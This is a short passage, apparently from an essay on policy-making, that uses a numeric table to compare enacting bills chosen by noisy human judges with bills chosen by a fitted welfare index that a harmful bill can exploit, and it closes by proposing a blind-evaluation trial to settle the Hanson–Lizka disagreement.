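This example uses the fitted index from earlier, with five weights, 100 judged policies and m = 1. Suppose a government has 100 bills, whose real gains have a standard deviation of 1, and enacts the one rated highest by either the judges or the index. Suppose also that there may be one extra bill, written to exploit the index, which would lower real welfare by 5 but which the index overrates by 20. If this bill is there, the government always enacts it when using the index and practically never when using the judges. The last column shows the probability of such a bill above which the judges are the better choice.

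| Judges' typical error (s) | Real gain using judges | Real gain using the index | Highest acceptable chance of the harmful bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.75 | None |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.69 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.50 | 14% |

Even when the judges are very noisy, a fairly small chance of a bill like this makes the index the worse choice. Hanson would object that some harmful bills fool judges every time, as a popular but damaging import quota might. A 10 percent chance of an equally harmful bill of that kind raises the acceptable chance of the first kind in the middle row from 9 to about 18 percent.

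Hanson expects large and consistent errors in unaided judgement, and thinks small trials will reveal most of the gaps in an index before a country relies on it. Lizka expects people to keep finding new gaps for as long as they benefit from it. A trial could help settle this by having independent evaluators, who didn't know the scores, investigate what an index's highest-rated bills had done for people. They would need to do the same for bills that legislators had chosen without an index.
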